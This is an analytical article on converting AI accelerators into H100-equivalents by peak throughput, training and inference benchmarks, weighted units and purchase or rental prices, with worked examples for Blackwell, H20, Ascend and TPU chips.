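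Blackwell shows the same pattern in MLPerf. In v5.0, the GB200's measured ratio of 2.1 was 83% of its FP8 peak ratio. In v5.1, FP4 raised the measured ratio to 3.0, but that is only 59% of the 5.05 obtained by dividing the GB200's FP4 peak by the H100's FP8 peak.

### Chinese chips

Chinese accelerators are almost absent from MLPerf Training. A research institute in Shenzhen entered Huawei's original Ascend 910 in 2020, but there appear to be no entries for the 910B, the 910C or any Cambricon chip. A chip-minute ratio therefore cannot be calculated for the chips that make up most of China's domestic supply.

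The best substitutes are Huawei's own papers. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes training a 135-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascends and reports an MFU of more than 50%. The chips have 64 GB of memory each, which fits the 910B. Meta reached 43% with the same number of H100s on Llama 3, also a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. At 16 bits, the 910B's most commonly quoted peak is 0.32 of the H100's:

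0.32 × (50 ÷ 43) = about 0.37 H100e

The result is less favorable for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and requires much more communication. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports an MFU of 30% on about 6,000 Ascends, up from 18.9% before its engineers optimized the system. DeepSeek-V3, which has a similar design and size, achieved 343 TFLOP/s per H800, or 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Comparing the two models' throughput per chip puts the Ascend at about 0.28 H100e.

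The papers suggest that the 910B's peak ratio is roughly right for training, at least when Huawei's own engineers write the software. But an MFU of 50% means 140 TFLOP/s on the slowest version of the 910B and 200 on the fastest, so the dense-model ratio could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.47. Other developers may also do worse than Huawei. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascends, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. No comparable figure has been published for Cambricon's Siyuan 590, so its disputed specifications can't be checked this way.

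### The H100 gets faster too

Software improvements also raise the H100's score, which lowers every other chip's ratio. Nvidia reported that 512 H100s trained GPT-3 27% faster in the June 2024 round than a year earlier. A newer chip rated at 3.0 H100e against the 2023 result would be rated at 2.4 against the 2024 result, with no change in its own speed.

Independent tests found an even larger gain. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025), SemiAnalysis ran successive versions of Nvidia's software on 128 H100s. During 2024, MFU on a GPT-3-sized model rose from 34% to 54% in BF16 (a speedup of roughly 1.6x) and from about 30% to 40% in FP8 (roughly 1.3x). Nvidia's MLPerf entries probably gained less because its engineers had already tuned them by hand, while SemiAnalysis used the software ordinary customers get.

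Nvidia's recent ratios compare Blackwell entries, which it keeps improving, with old Hopper ones. The comparison behind its v5.1 claims uses entries from as far back as v4.1, a year earlier. Some of Blackwell's apparent gain over Hopper may therefore come from software improvements that would also have helped the older chip, though not FP4, which the H100 does not support.

Results for newer chips usually have more room to improve. In June 2026, the GB300 used 9,000 chip-minutes on DeepSeek-V3 with 512 GPUs and 11,300 with 2,048. By November, Nvidia needed 8,200 with 1,024. Interpolating between the June results gives about 10,100 for 1,024 GPUs, so performance per chip rose by roughly a fifth in five months, assuming the target stayed the same.

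### Who enters, and what they run

MLPerf results show what a chip can do when experts tune it for a known task. All submitters have a reason to tune their systems well, but some have more resources to do it than others. On Llama 3.1 8B in v6.0, an entry with 32 GB200 GPUs used about 1,250 chip-minutes, while one with 64 used 1,060. Scaling losses should make the larger system less efficient, so the smaller one was probably not as well tuned. The GB300 looks 1.9 times as fast as the GB200 at 32 GPUs, but only 1.3 times as fast at 64.

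Companies also choose which tasks to enter. In v6.0, Nvidia entered all seven. AMD entered three: two language models and the image generator FLUX.1 (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Dive into AMD’s MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*). No company submitted results for a non-Nvidia chip on DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.1 405B, the tasks most like the training runs that fill large clusters. If companies avoid tasks on which their chips do badly, their ratios based on the remaining tasks will be too high.

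MLCommons replaces tasks as models change, which makes it difficult to follow a ratio over time. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025), v5.1 replaced BERT, an older language model, with Llama 3.1 8B, and Stable Diffusion v2 with FLUX.1. Of the seven tasks in v5.0, only Llama 2 70B LoRA was still in the suite by v6.1, less than 18 months later. It is also one of the least representative tasks, since the fastest systems finish it in 24 seconds.

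Even the larger tasks are short. The fastest DeepSeek-V3 entry in v6.0 took 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, while developers train real models for weeks or months. During these longer runs, chips fail and engineers have to restart from a saved copy. A new type of system that breaks down often could set an MLPerf record but deliver fewer H100e over a month than its chip-minutes imply.

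## Measuring capacity to run models

A GB300 GPU counts as 2.5 H100e by peak 8-bit throughput and as 4 to 5 on the training tasks that Nvidia reports. For running AI agents, which are models that work through many steps and use tools, it is equivalent to about 25 H100s by Epoch AI's newest measure. Inference depends on how much memory a chip has, how quickly it can read that memory and how many other chips it can exchange data with at high speed, which a ratio of peak arithmetic rates does not measure.

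### Prefill and decoding

A language model answers a request in two stages. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once, and decoding then produces the answer one token at a time. During both stages, the chip stores intermediate results (keys and values) for each token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the entire text again for each new token.

In prefill, a chip can fetch a parameter from memory once and use it for thousands of prompt tokens, so arithmetic is usually the limit. In decoding, it can use the parameter for only one new token per user, and it must also read every user's KV cache, so memory bandwidth is often the limit. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the length of either stage with a simple rule, which works because a chip can calculate and load data at the same time:

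Time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak throughput) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Take a model with 30 billion parameters in an 8-bit format. In each decoding step, the chip reads 30 GB of parameters, however many users share the batch. It also performs about 60 billion operations per user, because every parameter takes one multiplication and one addition. An H100 needs 9.0 milliseconds for the reading and 0.03 milliseconds for each user's arithmetic. Ignoring the KV cache, arithmetic becomes the limit only above a certain batch size:

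Break-even batch = peak throughput ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

This comes to 295 users for the H100 and 37 for the H20. Model size doesn't matter, because reading and arithmetic both grow in proportion to it.

The H20 counts as 0.15 H100e by arithmetic throughput, but its memory bandwidth is 4.0 TB/s, 1.19 times the H100's 3.35 TB/s. The table applies the rule to the 30-billion-parameter model, with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. It assumes both chips reach their peak rates and again leaves out KV cache reads.

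| Job | H100 (seconds) | H20 (seconds) | H20 in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill for 32 users | 7.8 | 51.9 | 0.15 |
| Decoding for 32 users | 9.0 | 7.5 | 1.19 |
| Both stages for 32 users | 16.7 | 59.4 | 0.28 |
| Both stages for 32 users, 90% of each prompt already in the cache | 9.7 | 12.7 | 0.77 |
| Both stages for one user | 9.2 | 9.1 | 1.01 |

The fourth row is closest to a coding agent's workload. An agent sends its whole history with every request, and an operator who has kept the KV cache from the previous request can skip prefill for most of that history. This helps the H20, which has low arithmetic throughput, because it reduces the amount of arithmetic needed.

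Reading the cache also raises the H20's ratio. With 64 users and no cache to read, arithmetic limits the H20's decoding speed, and its ratio falls to 0.69. If each user's cache takes up 0.5 GB, both chips have to read 62 GB per step instead of 30 GB. Memory bandwidth then limits both chips, and the ratio returns to 1.19, ignoring the arithmetic that the cache itself requires.

Estimates of China's computing capacity depend heavily on the measure used. The roughly one million H20s that Nvidia shipped in 2024 count as 150,000 H100e by arithmetic speed and about 1.2 million by memory bandwidth.

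### Memory size and links between chips

Replacing the arithmetic ratio with a bandwidth ratio would correct the H20's score but create other errors. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research division, treats memory capacity and the time chips spend synchronizing with one another as limits alongside bandwidth in its model.

The H200 is a useful test because it has the same peak throughput as the H100 and 1.43 times the memory bandwidth. Amazon's guidance to cloud customers, quoted in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), implies that the H200 is only 1.09 times as fast as the H100. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, a venture capital firm's collection of benchmark results, reports a gain of 1.9 times from more bandwidth at equal FLOP/s, apparently for the same pair of chips.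 The extra bandwidth alone cannot explain a gain that large, and the H200's larger memory probably accounts for some of it by leaving room to serve more users at once.

Bandwidth ratios are also a poor measure of chips with a different kind of memory. Analysts usually count the bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks that sit beside the processor in a GPU or TPU. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Groq's LPU has no HBM. It keeps data in memory built into the chip, which has a bandwidth of 150 TB/s. An LPU would count as zero H100s by HBM bandwidth and about 45 by total bandwidth. Neither number is much use, because on-chip memory is small and a large model has to be spread over many such chips.

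Memory size can matter more than a comparison of chip specifications suggests, because a model's parameters take up a fixed amount and only the remainder is available for users' KV caches. Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, takes up 500 GB in a 4-bit format. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, which leaves 17.5 GB per chip after loading the model. A server with eight B300s has about 2,300 GB, which leaves 225 GB per chip. The B300 therefore has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but 13 times the free space. An operator could narrow the gap by spreading the model over more H100s, but those chips would then have to communicate over the much slower links between servers.

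Fast links let more chips share the reading of the parameters. When a batch is large enough to need all of Kimi K2.6's parameters at every step, each of eight Blackwell GPUs reads 62.5 GB in 7.8 milliseconds. In an NVL72 rack, which joins 72 GPUs by fast links, each reads 6.9 GB in 0.9 milliseconds. Wing VC also lists gains in measured throughput from changing only the links between identical chips. A Blackwell GPU in a rack has a peak throughput only about 10% higher than a standalone one.

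### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

To address these problems, Epoch AI published *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) on November 9, 2026. It introduces the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic. The index estimates how much agentic work each chip can do on a fixed set of modeled workloads, and its reference chip is the GB300 instead of the H100.

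Three quantities define a chip's position on any inference workload:

Throughput per chip = requests served at once per chip × output speed per request

Output speed is the rate, in tokens per second, at which a user receives an answer. An operator can raise throughput by serving more requests at once, but each answer then arrives more slowly. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) presents an earlier Epoch AI model of this tradeoff. For each cost per token, it searches for the batch size and the way of dividing a language model among chips that give the fastest output. The result is a curve for each language model, so an index that gives each chip one score has to fix the output speed or average over several.

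The table converts the scores that Nexithon Technologies reports from the index into multiples of an H100.

| Chip | H100e by peak 8-bit throughput | Index score (GB300 = 1) | Index score (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1 |
| B300, in servers of eight | 2.27 | 0.53 | 13 |
| GB300, in racks of 72 | 2.53 | 1.00 | 25 |

The B300 and GB300 use the same silicon, and their 8-bit ratings differ by 11%. The GB300 scores 1.9 times as high on the index because it can exchange data quickly with 71 other GPUs instead of seven. But most of Blackwell Ultra's lead doesn't depend on the rack. Even in a server of eight, a B300 counts as about 13 H100s, though it has only 2.3 times the arithmetic performance and 2.4 times the bandwidth of one. The free-space calculation for Kimi K2.6 also gave 13. The match is partly luck, since the index has its own workloads, but it makes such a high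 score easier to believe.

The index is an estimate from a model of how chips behave, so its accuracy depends on how efficiently real software uses the hardware. The model that Epoch AI built in May 2026 to estimate the world's token supply gives an idea of the size of the correction. It puts Kimi K2.6 on an NVL72 rack of GB200s, with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. For a batch of B users, the two limits are:

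- Arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds
- Memory: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Nearly all of the 869 milliseconds is spent reading the parameters a thousand times, once per output token. This time doesn't grow with the number of users, so larger batches are more efficient up to about 870 users. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users only slows each of them down.

Epoch AI then compared the model's predictions with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, the previous version. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak throughput and only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with an extra delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes time spent moving data between GPUs, which the model doesn't represent separately. With these corrections and an allowance for a common technique that drafts several tokens ahead, the estimate for one rack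 fell from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

Request length matters even more than these corrections. By the same model, the world's GB200s and GB300s could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. A score for agentic work is therefore a poor guide to capacity for short chatbot conversations, and the ratio of 25 should not replace 2.5 in every calculation.

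### A 4.6-fold increase in one year

Li combined the index with Epoch AI's data on chip sales to estimate that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit throughput grew 2.6-fold. Capacity per H100e must therefore have risen by about 77%.

Nexithon Technologies attributes the difference to workload shape, memory and serving software. However, the workloads in the index are fixed, and if each chip has one score, better software can't raise the total either, which leaves the mix of chips as the explanation. According to the index, a GB300 supplies about ten times as much agentic capacity per H100e as an H100, so replacing one H100e of Hoppers with one H100e of GB300s leaves the 8-bit total unchanged but multiplies agentic capacity by about ten.

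A fleet containing only these two chips illustrates how large a shift would be enough. Suppose the GB300s' share of its 8-bit throughput rose from 30% to 62% while that throughput grew 2.6-fold:

2.6 × (0.38 + 0.62 × 9.9) ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 9.9) = about 4.6

The real stock also includes TPUs, B200s and many other chips, so these shares are not estimates of its actual makeup. The calculation still suggests that the gap is temporary. Once racks like the GB300's make up nearly all of the stock, the two growth rates will converge and stay close until a chip with a better balance of memory and arithmetic replaces those racks.

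In May, Epoch AI did not expect such a gap. It found that the world's memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and its arithmetic throughput 3.4-fold, and concluded that inference capacity would grow about as fast as arithmetic throughput. But its model assumed that every GPU was in a 72-GPU rack from the start, so the estimate excluded any growth from the move from smaller servers to racks.

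### InferenceX and AgentX

Measuring inference directly avoids the need for a model of the hardware. The largest public effort is InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis runs continuously on hundreds of chips. Until August 2026 it used single requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. SemiAnalysis varies the number of simultaneous requests and plots each chip's throughput against the speed that each user gets. A conversion ratio then takes one point from each chip's curve:

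Conversion ratio = the chip's tokens per second ÷ the H100's tokens per second, for the same model and speed per user

The choice of speed can change the ranking of chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* gives results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, as of July 2026:

| Chip | Tokens per second per GPU at 75 per user | Relative to B200 | Tokens per second per GPU at 100 per user | Relative to B200 |
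|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 255 | 1.00 | 117 | 1.00 |
| B300 | 247 | 0.97 | 193 | 1.65 |
| AMD MI355X | 91 | 0.36 | 57 | 0.49 |

The B200 and B300 have identical 8-bit ratings and perform almost the same at 75 tokens per second, but the B300 is 65% faster at 100 tokens per second. Software may explain part of the change, because SemiAnalysis uses the best tested software for each chip and the two chips ran different packages.

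*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, February 2026) compared Blackwell GPUs with the H100. According to a summary on the forum SemiWiki, Blackwell GPUs in 72-GPU racks reached up to about 100 times the throughput of a well-tuned H100 system when each user got fast output. The advantage shrinks at the highest speeds, where batches are so small that the work fits in one eight-GPU server and the rack's extra links are of little use.

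The agentic version, AgentX, followed in August. SemiAnalysis built it by recording sessions from consenting users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the published recordings contain no prompts or code, only the length and timing of each request, how much of it repeats earlier text and when the agent started helper agents. The test replays this pattern on each system. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that sessions can exceed a million tokens and that the systems can take more than 95% of the input from the cache.

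At launch, AgentX covered Nvidia's H200, B200, B300, GB200, GB300 and RTX Pro servers, and AMD's MI300X, MI325X and MI355X. It didn't cover the H100, so converting its results to H100e means using the H200 as a stand-in, which makes newer chips look somewhat worse than they would against an H100. It also didn't cover any Chinese chips.

Google's TPU v7 joined in November, after *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reported the first outside tests of it on single requests. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) gives most of the new results per dollar, which mixes speed with price, but they still show how much the ranking depends on the model and number format. On Qwen3.5, the TPU in FP8 beat the GB300 in FP8 at every speed per user and roughly matched the GB300 in FP4. On GLM-5.2, Nvidia's chips came out ahead in FP4, which reduced accuracy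 somewhat, while the TPU was the cheapest option in FP8.

Another agentic test, AA-AgentPerf, counts agents instead of tokens. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, replays coding sessions to find how many agents a system can serve at once while meeting targets for output speed and the wait before the first token. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 57.5 agents per GPU for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, a ratio of 41. The ratio per megawatt is about 24 because a GB300 draws more power.

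These tests give the GB300, or Blackwell racks generally, a wide range of scores:

| Measure | Compared with | Blackwell's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit throughput | H100 or H200 | 2.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | H100 | 2.4 |
| Inference Performance Index | H100 | About 25 |
| AA-AgentPerf, agents per GPU | H200 | 41 |
| AA-AgentPerf, agents per megawatt | H200 | 24 |
| InferenceX v2, fast output | H100 | Up to about 100 |

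The index's figure of 25 is near the bottom of the measured range, from 24 to a best case of about 100. The tests confirm that Blackwell's advantage in inference is many times its advantage in arithmetic, but they don't confirm the figure of 25.

Chips of the same generation differ much less. SemiAnalysis ran GLM 5.3 in AgentX at 135 tokens per second per user and measured 14,234 tokens per second per chip on the GB200 and 16,586 on the GB300, which is 17% more. The two chips have the same 8-bit rating, but the GB300's FP4 rating is 50% higher.

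Software can change a score as much as a new generation of hardware does. Wing VC records a 19-fold rise in throughput from software alone. Storage outside the chip also affects throughput. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested a server of eight B300s on recorded coding sessions. Nexithon Technologies reports that adding a shared store for old KV caches raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. Without it, 60% of the server's prefill work went to recomputing text it had already processed.

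### MLPerf Inference

MLPerf Inference is the counterpart to the training suite, and companies submit their own results to it too. Hart (2026) writes in *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS* that version 6.1, released on September 16, 2026, added tests of agentic inference and of a complete system that retrieves documents before answering.

MLPerf's advantage is that every submitter must follow fixed rules, but its coverage depends on who enters. Google stayed out of an earlier round, according to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. In the same round, a GB300 rack ran DeepSeek-R1 up to 2.7 times as fast as it had six months before, because of new Nvidia software. If nobody had retested the H100, a GB300 rated at 10 H100e on the older result would be rated at 27 on the newer one.

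In November 2026, MLCommons added MLPerf Endpoints, which publishes results for a range of loads instead of a single speed. Nvidia (2026) presented its Vera Rubin NVL72 system as the leader on the benchmark's agentic part. According to Nexithon Technologies, a Vera Rubin system handling 1,536 simultaneous requests produced 48,929 tokens per second in total, but each user got only 32, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second, but total output fell to 804. A buyer who needs fast answers can therefore use only a small part of the highest advertised throughput.

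Nexithon Technologies recommends comparing systems by goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every speed target. Goodput gives a fairer conversion ratio than raw throughput, as long as both chips must meet the same targets. The ratio still depends on the targets, because a strict one can reduce an older chip's goodput to almost zero and make the newer chip's ratio very large.

### A weighted unit: D-PIN

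An analyst can also average several specifications into one unit instead of modeling or measuring each workload. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a unit for D-PIN, a network of small data centers in Shanghai. The D-PIN standardized compute unit combines arithmetic, memory size, memory bandwidth, interconnect and energy, each relative to an H100 SXM. The paper then corrects the score for communication losses between chips and for overheating, faults and competing jobs.

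The result depends largely on the weights. A weighted average of only the H20's arithmetic (0.15) and bandwidth (1.19) is 0.36 if arithmetic gets 80% of the weight and 0.98 if it gets 20%. Multiplying the arithmetic and bandwidth figures gives 0.18. The Chinese cloud provider Tianyi Cloud defines its own compute unit using such a product, adjusted for the task.

Li and colleagues set the weights with an algorithm rather than by judgment. It adjusts the weights, keeping their sum at 1, until the scores match the chips' measured throughput as closely as possible. This ties the unit to real performance, but it also makes the weights depend on which tasks supplied the measurements. Fitting them to long prompts would favor arithmetic, while fitting them to decoding would favor bandwidth. The specifications also tend to rise together from one chip to the next, so it is hard to tell from the data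 which of them caused a gain. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for publishing the weights' uncertainty.

A deeper weakness of averaging is that spare bandwidth always raises a chip's score, whereas in a bottleneck model it adds nothing when arithmetic limits the chip's speed. A chip with one very strong specification can therefore have a score that implies a higher speed than it would reach on any workload.

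The paper's own results suggest that specifications are not enough to rate a chip. It gives each chip a published score, calibrated on measurements, and a second score calculated from the datasheet. The two scores differ by 10.5% for the H200 and 74.2% for AMD's MI300X, and by about 31% in the opposite direction for Huawei's Ascend 910B and the C500 from the Chinese company Muxi. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that calibration is necessary, and they state that nobody can reproduce the published scores from datasheets. An outside analyst therefore has to test a new chip before rating it in this unit.

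The D-PIN method rates its test site, which has 80 chips in ten servers, at 59.5 units. By peak throughput, the site's 16 H20s, 8 MI300Xs and 32 Ascend 910Bs come to about 23 H100e. The other 24 chips would have to average 1.5 H100e, more than an MI300X, for the site to reach 59.5 on that scale. The method evidently rates this hardware well above its peak throughput, as expected when a fifth of the chips are H20s.

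## Converting by price

A weighted unit like D-PIN's requires someone to decide how much arithmetic, memory and communication each count. Converting by price uses market prices instead, so a chip that costs or rents for twice as much as an H100 counts as two H100s. Prices also let analysts convert a company's spending into H100e when they don't know which chips it uses.

### Price as a score

The ratio can use either purchase prices or hourly rents, as long as both chips are priced the same way:

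Conversion ratio = the chip's price ÷ the H100's price

The argument for this method is that chips compete with each other. Suppose a B200 does three times as much useful work per hour as an H100 but rents for only twice as much. Customers will switch to B200s, pushing their rent up and the H100's down until neither is the better deal. The ratio of the rents then reflects everything customers care about, including memory, chip-to-chip links and software.

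However, the rents reflect the needs of customers who could use either chip. A company whose model barely fits on H100s might gain far more from a B200 than the rents imply, while a company with a small model might gain less. The argument also holds only if anyone can buy or rent either chip at the going price, which is often untrue.

A chip's purchase price also reflects what buyers expect several years of use to be worth, minus the cost of power. An old chip may therefore be worth little even though it still runs as fast as it did when new.

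### Purchase prices

The table divides each chip's purchase price by $25,000, the price used for an H100. Epoch AI estimated the purchase prices for its chip sales data, and most are for 2024 and 2025.

| Chip | Price | Ratio by price | Ratio at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | About $25,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | About $12,000 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia GB200 (one GPU) | $33,000–42,000 | 1.3–1.7 | 2.53 |
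| Nvidia GB300 (one GPU) | $38,000–49,000 | 1.5–2.0 | 2.53 |
| AMD MI300X | $10,000–15,000 | 0.4–0.6 | 1.32 |
| Google TPU v6e | About $4,100 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| Google TPU v7 | About $12,000 | 0.48 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | About $4,000 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | About $8,500 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

An H20 and a TPU v7 are equal when converted by price, although the v7 has nearly 16 times the 8-bit throughput. Memory can explain only part of this mismatch, and the rest comes from who sells each chip and who is allowed to buy it.

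Nvidia's profit margin is the largest factor. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. A TPU v7 costs Broadcom not much less to make, $4,600 to $5,500, but Google pays only about $12,000 for it because Broadcom's margin is around 60%. If Broadcom charged Nvidia's typical margin of 75%, a v7 that cost $5,000 to make would sell for $20,000 and count as 0.8 H100-equivalents.

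That is still only about a third of the v7's throughput ratio. Newer chips generally do more arithmetic per dollar. Even a GB200 GPU has 2.5 times the H100's throughput at about 1.5 times the price.

The TPU and Trainium prices are what Google and Amazon pay manufacturing partners for chips they design for their own data centers, not market prices. An outside company could not have bought a TPU v7 for $12,000. Amazon keeps more of the work in-house than Google does because it owns the chip designer Annapurna Labs, and its outside design partners reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs. Google and Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and those prices would be a better basis for a ratio.

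In China, by contrast, export controls raise prices relative to throughput. The H20 and Siyuan 590 are the only chips in the table with a higher ratio by price than by throughput. The H20's strength at inference justifies some of its price, but Chinese companies also had few alternatives. Servers with eight H800s sold for about $280,000, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI. That is close to SemiAnalysis' estimate of $270,000 for the H100 version, even though the H800 has slower links.

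The Siyuan 590's price rose while the chip stayed the same. Epoch AI divides Cambricon's revenue by the number of chips it sold and gets an average price of about 46,560 yuan in 2024 and 58,760 yuan in 2025, an increase of 26%. In 2024, the Chinese internet company ByteDance probably bought about 80% of the chips and may have negotiated a steep discount. In 2025, the US government restricted H20 exports, and demand for Chinese chips grew. At a constant H100 price of $25,000, the ratio of the Siyuan 590's price to the H100's rose from 0.26 to 0.34, partly because the exchange rate changed.

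Ratios also depend on what the price includes. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 rack costs $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, including CPUs and networking. That makes each GPU 1.8 to 2.0 H100-equivalents when divided by the $25,000 price of a bare H100, but only 1.3 to 1.4 when divided by roughly $35,000, the usual listed price per GPU of a complete H100 server.

Even the H100's price is uncertain. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that the company had earned $100 billion in revenue from 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China, an average of $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that the revenue was closer to $126 billion, which would mean an average of more than $30,000 if the count of 4 million is right. It suspects that some of the difference comes from rounding or from revenue for complete servers.

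### Performance per dollar

Comparing each chip's ratio by total processing performance (TPP) with its ratio by price gives a measure of value for money:

Performance per dollar = ratio by TPP ÷ ratio by price

If prices were proportional to TPP, every chip would provide the same TPP per dollar as the H100 and score 1. Relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000, Epoch AI gives the H20 a score of 0.32, the GB200 1.76, the GB300 2.33, Trainium2 4.38 and the TPU v6e 5.88. The v6e therefore provides 18 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20. Epoch AI warns that using procurement costs raises the TPU and Trainium scores, since an outside buyer would probably have to pay more.

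The GB300 scores higher than the GB200 because TPP includes FP4 throughput. Under the 8-bit rule, which excludes FP4, the GB300's score would fall from 2.33 to about 1.55, below the GB200's 1.76, because it costs about 15% more. A buyer who doesn't use FP4 would get more memory for the higher price, but no more arithmetic throughput.

Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar across all chips sold in each quarter rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It rose by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips replaced older ones.

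### Rental prices

Rents respond faster than purchase prices to changes in supply and demand. They also cover chips that Nvidia has almost stopped selling new. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives these hourly rents for November 28, 2026:

| Chip | Rent per GPU-hour | Ratio by rent | Ratio at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
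| H200 | $6.88 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| B200 | $9.52 | 3.23 | 2.27 |
| B300 | $10.85 | 3.68 | 2.27 |

The Blackwell price ratios are more favorable than peak throughput suggests, and the B200's is close to its ratio of about 3.5 in the MLPerf fine-tuning task. But they are far below the results for agentic inference. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index rates a B300 at 13 H100s, so a B300 would rent for about $38 an hour if it cost the same per unit of work as an H100. Either the index overstates the B300's advantage, or many people who still rent H100s use them for work that gains much less from newer chips.

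The H200's ratio is harder to explain because the chip improves on the H100 only in memory, and SemiAnalysis gave both chips the same average selling price in 2024. The extra memory may have become more valuable as models grew. The H200 may also have been scarce, since its rent rose 14.7% in one week. EconoTimes calls all these prices "implied" without naming the index, so they may not represent completed rentals.

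Scarcity can change the ratios quickly. A week earlier, the B300 rented for about $11.51 and the H100 for $2.89, so the B300 counted as 4.0 H100e rather than 3.7. EconoTimes suggests customers may have expected the supply of B300s to improve. A company that kept the same 100,000 B300s all week would have lost about 30,000 H100e.

TPUs have no comparable public index. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page lists rental indexes for the A100, H100, H200, B200, B300 and AMD's MI300X, but none for TPUs or Trainium. Many companies compete to rent out Nvidia chips, but customers have mostly had to rent TPUs from Google, so Google's list price would reflect its pricing strategy as much as the chip's usefulness.

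### Advertised rates, transactions and contracts

The H100 had at least two plausible hourly rental prices in October 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 on October 16. The median advertised price that week was $3.53, 29% higher, based on 36 listings from 34 providers.

The two measures cover different markets. The transaction index tracks neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in AI chips) and gives more weight to large rentals. The advertised rates are for on-demand use, and every listing counts equally. Large customers may well pay less than the advertised rate, but because of these differences, the 29% gap doesn't measure their discount.

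Mixing transaction prices with advertised prices would distort a conversion. A chip that rents for $7.00 counts as 2.6 H100e at the H100's transaction price but 2.0 at the H100's advertised price.

The length of the contract can matter even more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave gets about $40 million a year per megawatt of computing capacity on contracts of three to six months, while five-year contracts come to between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. The contracts may also differ in their chips and services, so length may not explain the whole gap. Still, a ratio of one chip's short-term rent to another's long-term rent could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

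Financial companies are trying to make these prices more consistent. S&P Global's energy data division introduced daily GPU prices on December 1 (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). They cover on-demand rentals of the H100, H200, B200 and B300, as well as cheaper rentals that the provider can interrupt. S&P gives each price both per GPU-hour and per million output tokens.

If a chip's price per token reflects the cost of producing tokens on that chip, dividing its hourly price by its token price gives the number of tokens it produces per hour. Comparing that output with the H100's could then convert the chip's inference performance to H100-equivalents.

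The exchange operator CME Group also plans futures, contracts that let companies fix a price in advance. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) describes contracts based on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 rental indexes. Each covers one month's rental of one chip (财联社, *AI算力开启金融化时代*, 2026). At $2.95 an hour, a month of H100 time is worth about $2,150. But CME did not get approval from the US futures regulator in time for its planned October launch (Campbell, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*).

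If the contracts start trading, dividing the B200's futures price by the H100's will give the market's forecast of their conversion ratio. Peak-throughput and benchmark methods cannot provide a forecast because they measure only what a chip can do now.

### Converting spending into H100-equivalents

Many companies' spending is better known than their chips. To convert it, an analyst divides by the average price of one H100e:

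H100e bought = spending ÷ purchase price per H100e

H100e rented = annual spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

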